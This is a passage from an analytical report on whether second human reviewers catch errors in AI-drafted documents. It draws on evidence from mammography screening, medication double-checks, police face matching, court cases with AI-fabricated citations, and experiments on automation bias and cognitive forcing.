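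The radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women whose examinations the AI flagged as extra high risk, although they were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Of the 189 recalled, 136 had cancer. This is a rare field measurement of how often professionals reject an AI's output, but the interim analysis came too early to show how many of the other 301 women had a cancer that the radiologists missed.

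MASAI supports the idea of concentrating a company's second reviewers where errors are most likely, but it does not show that a single reviewer is enough for the other documents. The trial introduced triage and detection help together, so the single readers may have done well because the AI marked suspicious areas. Fifteen of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience, and the other was not allowed to read alone.

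The risk score also performed well outside the trial, in two retrospective studies of the same version of the AI, where 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. A company would need similar evidence that its own triage puts most of the faulty letters in the high-risk group. Asking the AI how confident it is in a letter it drafted would not provide this evidence, because an AI that had overlooked the appeal decision would have no basis for reporting low confidence in its count of three warnings. A simpler rule might work better, such as sending a letter to a second reviewer if the employee has ever appealed against a warning.

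MASAI's triage also served a different purpose from the severity test for high-risk content. Any missed cancer could be serious, so the AI only had to estimate how likely cancer was. Documents vary both in how likely they are to contain an error and in how serious that error would be. A company could use the severity test to separate dismissal letters from canteen notices, then use the chance of error to decide which dismissal letters need a second reviewer. If it used only the chance of error, the adviser could spend time on a canteen notice full of mistakes while a dismissal letter with one serious mistake went out after a single check.

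### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient gets it. In an independent double check, the second nurse verifies the drug, dose and patient without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying, "This is five millilitres for bed six, isn't it?" An adviser who sees the manager's approval before reading a letter is doing a primed check.

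Safety organisations advise hospitals to use independent checks selectively, even for high-alert drugs, which are the most likely to cause serious harm if staff make a mistake. According to ECRI's *Double Checks for High-Alert Medications* (2021), the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) believes these checks reduce the risk of error but are not appropriate for every high-alert drug. Patient Safety Solutions (2024) notes that the latest lists of such drugs from ISMP and its Canadian counterpart both repeat the advice to limit double checks. It suggests that having a second person check the programming of pumps that deliver some chemotherapy drugs is a good use of double checks, though accidents have happened there despite supposed double checks.

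In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses in a children's hospital double-checked medication doses. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses and recorded each check. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Almost all the nurses were following the policy as they understood it, but they gave a second opinion, through an independent check, for only 36 of these doses (1.0%). They did a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%) and an incomplete check or none for the other 231.

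These mandatory checks had no clear effect on errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Westbrook and colleagues conclude that primed checks gave no benefit over single checks. That conclusion is a little too strong, because so few doses went without a full double check that the study could have missed a moderate benefit. But each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, and a hospital could reasonably expect clearer results for that much work.

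The checks seemed to work better when nurses chose to do them. Policy did not require a second check for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses double-checked 416 of them anyway. The odds of an error were 29% lower for these 416, and the errors were potentially less serious. Nurses may check more attentively when they have a specific doubt. The nurses who asked for a second check may also have been more careful to begin with, or had more time.

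In the simulation described earlier, nurses who checked separately caught more errors than nurses working alone. The hospital's policy could not produce that benefit if its nurses almost never checked separately.

For their systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues (2019) found only 13 studies and insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors or less harm than single-checking. Most of the studies that compared the two did not define independent checking or measure whether staff did it. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, ISMP agrees that good studies are lacking but still recommends judicious use of independent checks. The two positions are compatible because studies made up mostly of primed checks can't show whether independent ones work.

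One older study did find fewer errors with two nurses. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that study's error rates as 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, and notes that the original researchers doubted whether such a small difference mattered. If the checks took as long as those Westbrook and colleagues timed, a hospital would spend about 124 hours on checking for each error it avoided. That could be worthwhile for a drug that can kill but not for a mild painkiller.

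A check can also fail because it leaves out the step that contains the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present when nurses did the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the error. In the other 15 they don't appear to have checked that step. A written list of what to verify might help with skipped steps, but probably not with errors that nurses miss while checking.

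Medication checks resemble document review more closely than mammography does, because nurses compare something a colleague has prepared with a written source. Medication checks and document review can both miss errors in that source. If the prescription is wrong, two nurses can both confirm the wrong dose because it matches the prescription, just as the manager and the adviser could both confirm that the letter matched the AI's summary.

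### Checking face matches

Police officers who use live facial recognition check an AI's output directly, deciding whether to act on each match the software proposes. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's trial deployments in London for a report published in 2019. Officers assessed 42 matches and rejected 16 as not credible. They tried to stop the other 26 people and lost four of them in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that 14 had been misidentified.

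Even if all 16 rejections were correct, the officers caught only 16 of 30 false matches, a miss rate of 47%. If some of the rejected matches were right, the miss rate was higher. The sample was small, the software was old, and the officers were working quickly in busy streets.

The deployments can't show how much the AI Act's requirement for two separate verifications would help. If a second officer also missed 47% of false matches, independently of the first, about seven of the 14 wrong stops would still have happened. The number could well be higher, because the software selects people who look like someone on the watchlist, and a close resemblance is likely to fool both officers.

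The officers' rejection rate alone is also weak evidence of how well they checked. They rejected 38% of the matches, but most of the people they stopped were still the wrong ones. Similarly, if a company's second reviewers reject 1% of AI-drafted letters, the company can't tell whether the AI is very good or the reviewers are hardly reading unless it knows how many letters were faulty.

### What observation leaves out

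Organisations tend to add checks where they expect trouble, which can make the checks look harmful. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked only high-alert drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. Units with no double check did not differ clearly from those that checked everything. It is more likely that some units introduced targeted checks after a run of errors, or are more willing to report errors, than that checking only the dangerous drugs is worse than checking none.

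The same problem would arise if the warehouse company compared letters with one reviewer to letters with two. The letters with two would probably involve more illness, more appeals and longer records, so they might contain more errors even if the second reviewer was excellent. MASAI avoided this problem by randomly assigning women to the two procedures.

Records of checks can also be misleading. In the children's hospital, a log that recorded only whether two nurses had taken part would have shown about 94% compliance, but only the observers could see that nearly all the checks were primed. The nurses knew that someone was watching, so they may check even less carefully on an ordinary day. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles, none of which would appear in a log of two names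 and a time. ECRI's *Independent Double Checks* reports that many staff think the main purpose of a second check is to share responsibility, and two signatures do that whether or not anyone looks for errors.

Errors that nobody catches are the hardest to count. Screening programmes find many of theirs because a missed cancer usually grows until a doctor diagnoses it, and a cancer registry then links it to the earlier mammogram, though this takes years. A wrong dismissal letter comes to light only if the employee notices the mistake, can prove it and thinks a challenge is worth the trouble.

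A company that counts only complaints and rejected drafts will therefore underestimate its errors, and it won't know by how much. It could learn more by randomly assigning some letters to one reviewer and the rest to two, then having someone else check a sample from each group against the original folders before the letters go out. If perhaps 2% of drafts contain serious errors, the company would need thousands of letters to measure the difference reliably, so a single warehouse could not do this.

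## Reported failures of review

Organisations rarely publish what their reviewers missed. But when judges find a false statement in a court filing, they often question the people responsible and record the answers in a public opinion. Most of the well-documented failures therefore concern legal documents, and most involve citations to cases that don't exist or don't support the argument.

### Two people who relied on each other

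In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, which the California Court of Appeal decided on 10 July 2026, a lawyer and a paralegal each failed to check the same quotations. During recesses in another trial, the lawyer used generative AI to add material to an appeal brief. His office's protocol required a person to verify all AI output against primary sources, so he asked his paralegal to check the additions. She had verified every source in an earlier draft, but after a brief exchange with him, she believed he had verified the new material himself. The brief went to the court with fictitious quotations on central points. Reason published long extracts from the opinion.

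The other side found some of the false statements and asked for sanctions. The lawyer withdrew the statements more than three months later, only days before oral argument. The court fined him $1,500 and, according to California Attorney's Fees' *Appeal Sanctions, Paralegal Time, Reasonableness Of Fees*, ordered him to report the matter to the State Bar.

The court held that the protocol would have been inadequate even if the paralegal had done the check. State Bar guidance requires a lawyer to review AI output, and this lawyer had never planned to read the cases or ask another lawyer to read them. The judges also thought he should have been suspicious, because the quotations stated exactly the proposition he wanted and he had found nothing as good when he researched the same issue for the trial. One supposedly came from the state's Supreme Court 26 years earlier.

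The court applied a rule about lawyers' duties that is stricter than this particular error requires. A paralegal who searched for an invented quotation would have found no match, just as a lawyer would. Legal training matters more for judging whether a real case supports the argument. The paralegal's earlier check was also sound for the draft it covered, but the lawyer then changed that draft.

A Mississippi case shows that a second signature can add little protection. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Judge Sharion Aycock fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 in June, after both sides in a civil case filed AI-assisted briefs citing non-existent cases. She barred two of them from her district's court for two years and warned against "serving as a rubberstamp when acting as local counsel". If local counsel, who practise in the area and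 join a case alongside lawyers from elsewhere, sign on trust, the document has two signatures but perhaps nobody has checked it. Partners in the social loafing experiments similarly left the checking to each other.

### Rulings that skipped the review

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges issued rulings containing errors that AI had introduced. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, later questioned them, and both wrote letters explaining what had happened.

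In Mississippi, a law clerk working for Judge Henry Wingate used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order. The court issued the order on 20 July, and the judge replaced it on 23 July after the defendants asked him to clarify or correct it. According to Wingate (2025), every draft in his chambers normally goes through several levels of review, including cite-checking software whose results the clerks verify, but someone had posted an early draft of this order before any of that review.

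In New Jersey, a law school intern working for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for legal research on a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix. Neals (2025) writes that this broke the law school's policy and his own, which he had given staff only verbally. The court issued the draft opinion on 30 June, again before the usual review. The ABA Journal reports that Andrew Lichtman, a lawyer for CorMedix, wrote on 22 July to point out misstated case outcomes and fake quotations. The judge withdrew the opinion the next day.

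The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists the errors in the two orders together: misquoted state law, references to people unconnected to the case, and invented quotations attributed to defendants.

These accounts come from the judges themselves and are not fully independent of each other. Both letters contain the phrase "an early draft that had not gone through the standard review process", and other sentences also match almost word for word. Neither judge explains how a draft could reach the public docket without their approval. The omission matters because the drafts never reached review, and the two remedies mostly strengthen the review itself.

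Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it comes to him. The clerks also print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach the printouts to the final draft. This helps expose invented cases, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist and even a hurried reader would notice a missing printout. The printouts would not reveal a person wrongly named as a party, which a reviewer can catch only by checking the case file. Neals put his ban on AI in writing and says he has enhanced his multi-level review, but he gives no details.

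A lawyer working alone can skip the check too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, an employment case, the worker's lawyer used AI to help draft the appeal briefs. Proskauer (2025), a law firm that advises employers, reports that 21 of 23 citations attributed quotations or topics to cases that did not contain them, and that some of the cases were invented. The California Court of Appeal (2025) found that the lawyer missed this because he had not read the cases, and fined him $10,000. *Noland* is well documented, but the faulty document was a lawyer's brief rather than an employer's letter. An employer's AI-drafted letter usually enters the public record only if the employee brings a claim and the tribunal asks how the employer wrote it.

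### Second checks that missed the error

In *Payne v. State*, the second approver was a judge. Hannah Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years in Georgia for murder and other crimes, asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, the assistant district attorney on the case, used AI to draft the prosecution's brief and a proposed order denying the request. American judges often invite one side to draft an order for them to sign. The trial judge issued this one as drafted, according to the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026). According to the Georgia Supreme Court, the signed order contained nine citations to cases that don't exist or don't support the point they were cited for.

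Chief Justice Nels Peterson raised the citations at oral argument in the appeal in March 2026. Leslie told him she did not believe they had been in the order she prepared. She later admitted in an affidavit that she had used AI. According to the court's opinion, quoted in Reason's *Georgia High Court Admonishes D.A.'s Office*, she had verified none of the citations and had identified twelve more bad ones in her trial-court briefing. The court suspended her from practising before it for six months and cancelled the trial judge's order, so Payne's request had to start again.

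The trial judge knew enough law to find the errors and had full authority to reject the draft. The opinion does not explain why he or she signed it, but a judge who regularly deals with the same prosecutors may well assume that their citations are real. The Supreme Court barred both sides' lawyers from drafting the replacement, which removes that temptation in this case. For other cases, it only encouraged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully and remember that AI may have written them. Two justices dissented from the admonishment of the district attorney's office, arguing that its head must be able to trust her staff to do their jobs professionally. The head of any large office has to rely on staff in this way, so a senior person's signature is often weak evidence that she opened the sources.

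A secondary citation review at Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm with more than 900 lawyers, missed AI-invented citations in an emergency motion that the firm filed in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings (Carrier Management, 2026). The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) dates the firm's apology to 18 April. In it, the firm admitted that the review had failed and that its lawyers had not followed its AI policy.

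The reports don't describe how that review worked. A reviewer who checked only the format of the citations would have found nothing wrong, because AI tools format citations very well. If the reviewer looked up the cases, it is much harder to understand how they missed the invented ones.

### Checkers without the knowledge or the sources

A Florida lawyer took on an appeal for free in 2025 and, because he lacked experience in appellate law, paid a freelance paralegal to help draft the brief. He read, finalised and filed it, and he admitted that it contained non-existent authority and fictitious block quotations (Florida District Court of Appeal, 2025). He was the only person checking the paralegal's work, despite his inexperience. In *Deghani v. Castro*, a New Mexico immigration case that Thomson Reuters describes, the lawyer hired a freelance attorney, so he had better reason to trust the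 draft, but he didn't check it at all.

In July 2025 Australia's federal employment department published a report by Deloitte on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for it. The errors came to light because Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, knew the subject well. He noticed that the report cited a book he had never heard of, supposedly by a colleague of his and on a topic outside her field. The book did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the recommendations were unaffected. The firm or the department could have found the false references by looking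 them up, but it is unclear whether either had assigned anyone to do so.

West Midlands Police made a similar mistake in advice on public safety. Before Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham in November 2025, the force gave the city's safety advisory group an intelligence assessment, and the group barred the visiting fans. The assessment mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the error came from a Google search, but in January 2026 he wrote to correct this, saying it came from Microsoft Copilot. The chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, found that confirmation bias had affected how the force gathered and used its information.

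Anyone with a list of past fixtures could have found in a minute that the match never took place. But a second officer who also believed that a ban was justified would have had little reason to check. Like the first officer, she would have been most likely to question evidence against a ban. A reviewer from outside the operation would have been more useful, for much the same reason that the warehouse adviser was better placed than a manager who had already decided on dismissal.

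Some errors are invisible in the finished text. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a Guardian report about an English police officer who uploaded a mother's interview transcripts to Copilot in an assault case and asked for a statement that would achieve the highest sentence and be "tear-jerking" enough to make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. A supervisor who read only the statement would have found it moving, and would have needed the prompt, or at least the transcripts to compare with the words attributed to the mother, to see the problem.

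Hopkins's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a check that worked. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, someone filed AI-generated court transcripts bearing a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber, who had never worked on the documents. Rereading the filed transcripts would not have helped, because everything that made them look trustworthy was forged.

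### The wrong version

The lawyer in *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026) normally had AI research and write the first draft, then verified each citation and revised. He told Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal that he had removed all the false citations this time too, but opened the wrong file while making his final edits and submitted the AI's original draft. He promised to confirm in future that he was filing the correct version.

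The court referred him to the Florida Bar anyway. It also found a worse problem in the revised draft that he said he had meant to file. Florida courts had settled by 1979 that the court had no jurisdiction over this kind of petition, but the draft cited none of the cases that said so. If his account is true, he caught every false citation but missed the law that decided the matter, because he had not looked for what the AI left out.

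According to AFP, a law clerk in Louisiana found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a motion in a personal injury case. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented. He fined the lawyer $1,000 in May 2026 and sent him on a three-hour course. Earlier checks of a document are of little use once an AI system has rewritten it, because the system may have changed more than the lines a reviewer flagged.

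### Which failures a second approval would have prevented

The table sorts the main cases by what went wrong. The answers in the last column are judgments, since nobody can rerun the cases with another reviewer.

| Case | What went wrong | Would a second approval have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wingate and Neals orders | No review before release | Only if staff could not issue a ruling without it |
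| *Noland* | The lawyer did not read the cases | Probably, if the second person looked them up |
| *Del Biaggio* | Each assumed the other had checked | Probably, if both had to approve the final text |
| Mississippi briefs | Signing on trust | Doubtful, since other lawyers had already signed |
| *Payne* | The judge signed a false draft | No, the judge was the second approver |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | The second check missed the errors | No, the firm already had one |
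| Florida free appeal | The checker lacked experience | Yes, with an experienced appellate lawyer |
| West Midlands Police | Nobody compared the claim with match records | Probably, with a reviewer outside the operation |
| *JMOR* | The lawyer filed an unchecked version | Only if the approval applied to that exact file |
| Louisiana motion | The lawyer did not review the AI's corrections | Yes, if the clerk had to approve the new draft |

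A second approval looks most useful where one person decided alone to file, as in *Noland*. It helps less where an organisation's policy already required a second check. Sullivan & Cromwell could add a third reader, but the false citations would probably get through again if that person checked the filing the same way the second reader did. The firm would learn more by finding out whether the second reader had opened the cited cases.

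The Wingate and Neals orders also show why the definition of dual approval includes a bar on release. Both judges already had more layers of review than most companies, but another layer makes no difference if a clerk can publish a draft without review. A docketing system that refused any ruling without the judge's approval would have stopped both drafts before publication, though the judges would still have had to read them properly.

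### Fewer fabricated citations in 2026

The most widely quoted count of invented citations comes from Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. At the end of 2025, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a worldwide total of 712 decisions, about 90% of them written that year. The Fifth Circuit (2026) cited the database in February when it concluded that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

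The trend then seems to have turned. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives a total of 2,334 cases by late November and the following counts for the year:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to about 23 November | 117 |

The count fell by 19% between the first and third quarters. If the fourth quarter continues at its pace so far, it would end with a count of about 200.

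Some of this decline may disappear as more cases come in. The four counts add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held 712 when that year began. If both figures count the same thing, Charlotin has since added over 230 older cases, about a third more. The third-quarter count would need to grow by only 23% to match the current first-quarter count. The first-quarter count will probably grow too, but by less, because people have had longer to find those cases.

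Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. That is plausible, but Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found less improvement in the free tools that many people without lawyers use. For *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-3.5 did much worse than the early GPT-4o models, but GPT-5.1 also did worse than those models, with a hallucination rate of 6.57%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1, so the results don't rule out a real improvement during 2026. Judges may also write less about fake citations now that these are familiar, which would lower the count because Charlotin includes a case only if the court discusses the AI use in more than a passing reference.

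British figures show no such turn yet. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and had collected 100 by October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). His collection includes suspected and disputed cases. Employment tribunals account for 24% of the entries, more than any other court or tribunal. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny.

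In Lee's collection, 64% of the entries involve people or companies without a lawyer, and 18% involve lawyers or their firms. Many of these cases were therefore not failures of an organisation's review, since someone representing himself at a tribunal usually has no colleague who could have been the second reviewer.

### Why the cases don't give a failure rate

To calculate how often review fails, we would need to know how many faulty drafts reviewers checked and how many they missed. Court records contain only some of the missed ones. When a paralegal finds a fake case and deletes it, the firm files the corrected brief and nobody outside the firm learns of the error.

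Suppose reviewers at one law firm check 1,000 drafts with invented citations and miss 10, while reviewers at another check 20 and miss 10. The first firm's miss rate is 1% and the second's is 50%, but they look the same in a database of court decisions because each has ten public failures.

Dividing the known cases by the total amount of litigation can suggest that fake citations are uncommon in litigation as a whole, but it doesn't show how often reviewers catch the ones they see. Liu and colleagues identified over 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations, and American federal courts had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. Social Science Space (2026) describes the known cases as a tiny share of American litigation. But a single case can involve dozens of filings, nobody knows how many of them AI helped to write, and courts don't detect every false citation.

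The known cases are also an unusual sample of errors. In *Del Biaggio*, the CorMedix lawsuit and the Prince bankruptcy, an opponent found the mistakes. Opponents have money, legal training and a strong reason to look, and employees and patients rarely have all three. Fake citations are also easy to prove. Omissions are probably under-represented everywhere, and the one in *JMOR* was found only because the judges knew the missing law.

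A better count would come from auditing documents instead of waiting for complaints, as has been done with scientific papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. Preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Courts could run a similar audit on their filings. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an AI agent with access to legal databases caught every non-existent citation but only 18.2% of wrong page references, often because free databases lack the official page numbers. Such an audit would count the errors that reached the court. Finding what share of errors reviewers missed would also require the drafts from before review, which law firms have little reason to hand over.

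## Procedures that keep a second review from becoming a formality

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, mostly laws, bills and official guidance, that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and found two flaws in them.

People mostly can't do what review policies ask of them. They follow bad advice from automated tools and overrule good advice. American judges, for example, have often overridden a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and have often been harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

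The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that a requirement for human oversight makes a poor tool look safe and shifts blame from the people who bought it to the people who operate it. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the software companies blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The warehouse company could shift blame in the same way on a smaller scale by buying an assistant that overlooks withdrawn warnings, adding a second signature, and disciplining the adviser when a wrong letter goes out.

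Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. An overseer can't look up the answer, and Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. But an overseer can check the number of live warnings in the folder. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task. Green's first flaw is therefore most serious for content such as candidate rankings and less serious for dates and quotations, while the second applies to both.

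Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at the Oxford Internet Institute, builds on this by treating overseers as democracies treat officials, with rules that assume some will be incompetent or have bad incentives. The proposals include rotating auditors, group decisions, institutions that check one another, and ways for affected people to challenge a result. Some of these conflict. For example, rotation stops auditors from growing too close to a client but also removes them once they have learned the system.

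Laux doubts that two people are enough to gain accuracy by pooling their judgments, and would add a third. That makes sense for a vote, since two people who disagree have no majority. But dual approval doesn't need a majority, because one objection stops the document. A second person can therefore help, as the nurses did when they checked medicines separately.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act gives providers the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, while employers control many of its causes, such as workload and training. They argue that employers should share the duty. Testing each oversight scheme would give the best evidence, but they expect lawmakers to find that too expensive to require everywhere. They also warn against overcorrection, in which reviewers reject sound output. A company comparing the procedures below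 should therefore count false alarms as well as missed errors.

### Recording a judgement first

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. In the most direct version, the adviser counts the live warnings in the folder and records the number before the software shows her the letter.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared ordinary AI suggestions, shown with explanations, with three forcing methods, which made people decide first, click to request the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. On questions where the AI was wrong, people chose correctly 49% of the time without AI, 8% with ordinary suggestions, and 27% with forcing. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. Across all the questions, including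 those where the AI was right, the two groups with AI did about equally well.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's verdict may help little if reviewers can revise their answer afterwards. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) gave 150 people three invented criminal cases with witness statements, and a supposed AI verdict that was wrong in the last case. Of those who judged that case before seeing the verdict, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards. But when the first group saw the AI's verdict and could revise their answer, only 43.2% were still right, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who responded to the AI's verdict straight away. Of the 74 people in the first group, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt.

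If a company lets the adviser quietly change "two" to "three" after reading the letter, it would lose much of the benefit. The software should keep her first answer and hold the letter whenever the numbers differ.

Judging first can lower accuracy when the AI is right. In the same experiment, 35.1% of the people who judged first got both of the other cases right, compared with 63.2% of those who had seen the AI's correct verdicts. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from judging first among 70 American doctors diagnosing written cases. Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI scored close to 90% alone, so its influence usually helped. Answering first added about a minute to the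 ten and a half minutes doctors otherwise spent on each case.

Asking reviewers to reflect has weaker support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. The assumptions group accepted faulty work less often than the what-if group, but not significantly less often than people who got no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group's feedback was less accurate than the no-question group's. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumption questions, but these results give little reason to add them to a busy adviser's screen.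 *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which none of the three forcing methods tested reduced the AI's influence.

The adviser can defeat the procedure by asking the manager for the number or by reading the draft in another window. Software can withhold the draft until she has entered her count, but it can't stop her from phoning the manager for the number.

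### Checking each claim against its source

In a claim-by-claim check, someone divides the letter into factual statements and attaches a source to each. The reviewer opens each source and marks its statement as supported, contradicted or not found. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions more, while sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. This fits the results with highlighted passages in the Los Angeles court experiment.

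If a dismissal letter contains 15 factual statements and each takes a minute to check, checking them all costs £10 at the adviser's rate of £40 an hour. That is cheap for a letter that can end someone's job, but the method can miss records the assistant didn't link, which is a serious gap. Suppose the assistant supports "three live written warnings" with links to the letters from February, May and August. All three letters are genuine, so an adviser who opens them may well mark the claim as supported, even though an appeal decision on a fourth, unlinked page withdrew the August warning.

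She therefore needs to treat "live" as a separate claim and look for evidence against it. To catch omissions, she needs to list every document in the folder and note whether the letter takes account of it. The extra work grows with the size of the folder, so a company might reserve it for dismissals and similar decisions.

A hurried reviewer can click every link and mark every claim as supported without reading the sources. Asking her to type the date or figure she found in each source makes this harder, but she could still copy it from the letter under review unless the software hides it there until she has answered.

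### Dividing the check by expertise

The company could have the manager check the attendance record, the adviser check the law and an occupational health nurse check the medical evidence. They would probably miss different things. The nurse would recognise why the hospital appointments mattered, and the adviser would know how a withdrawn warning affected the count.

Expertise alone gives limited protection from a wrong AI answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions right to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong, so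 the experiment doesn't show how often AI misleads radiologists in a clinic. It suggests that the nurse should read the health records before reading the AI's account of them.

When reviewers divide the work, each part may get only one check, so two people should still check the riskiest facts. One person should be responsible for looking for anything missing. Otherwise each specialist can define the job narrowly and treat an omission, such as a missing health note, as someone else's responsibility.

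### Planting known errors

Airport scanners sometimes add the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a harmless bag to test whether the screener notices. A company can similarly add letters with known mistakes to the adviser's queue. The software keeps these letters from being sent, records whether she caught the mistake, and then tells her.

Planted errors let the company calculate a miss rate, and the prospect of individual feedback restored people's effort in the Berlin experiments. But a few planted letters give only a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. If the adviser catches seven out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be between about 35% and 93%. If a department catches 70 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 60% to 79%. Reviewing 100 planted letters at half an hour each costs £2,000 in staff time, plus the work of writing them.

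Reviewers may learn to recognise the fake letters, particularly if the employees named in them aren't in the staff directory. They may also warn each other, or look only for the kinds of mistake the company usually plants. The company should therefore copy errors from real cases, and include omissions. It should also score how the adviser handles sound letters, because she could catch every planted error by rejecting everything.

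### Limiting the workload

A workload limit depends on how long a proper check takes. At half an hour per letter, the adviser can review 12 letters in a six-hour day. To clear 40 in a day, she would need three more colleagues. Otherwise, the company would have to accept a delay of several days.

Laux and Ruschemeier list workload and task complexity among the likely causes of automation bias, but a company can't work out from that how many more errors a 12-letter limit would catch. The better argument for a limit is that forty letters in six hours leaves only nine minutes for each.

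Managers can get around the limit by classing some dismissals as simple and counting each as half a letter, and reviewers may take extra work as a favour. Software can close the queue at 12, but the company also has to let the thirteenth letter wait. The limit also doesn't ensure that advisers use the time it gives them, and one could still spend only five minutes on each letter.

### AI as the second reviewer

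An AI system could read the whole folder in seconds, at any hour, without tiring or assuming that the manager had already checked it. It can't give the second approval, because a person has to take responsibility for issuing the document. It could still be a useful extra reader if it finds errors the first AI system made.

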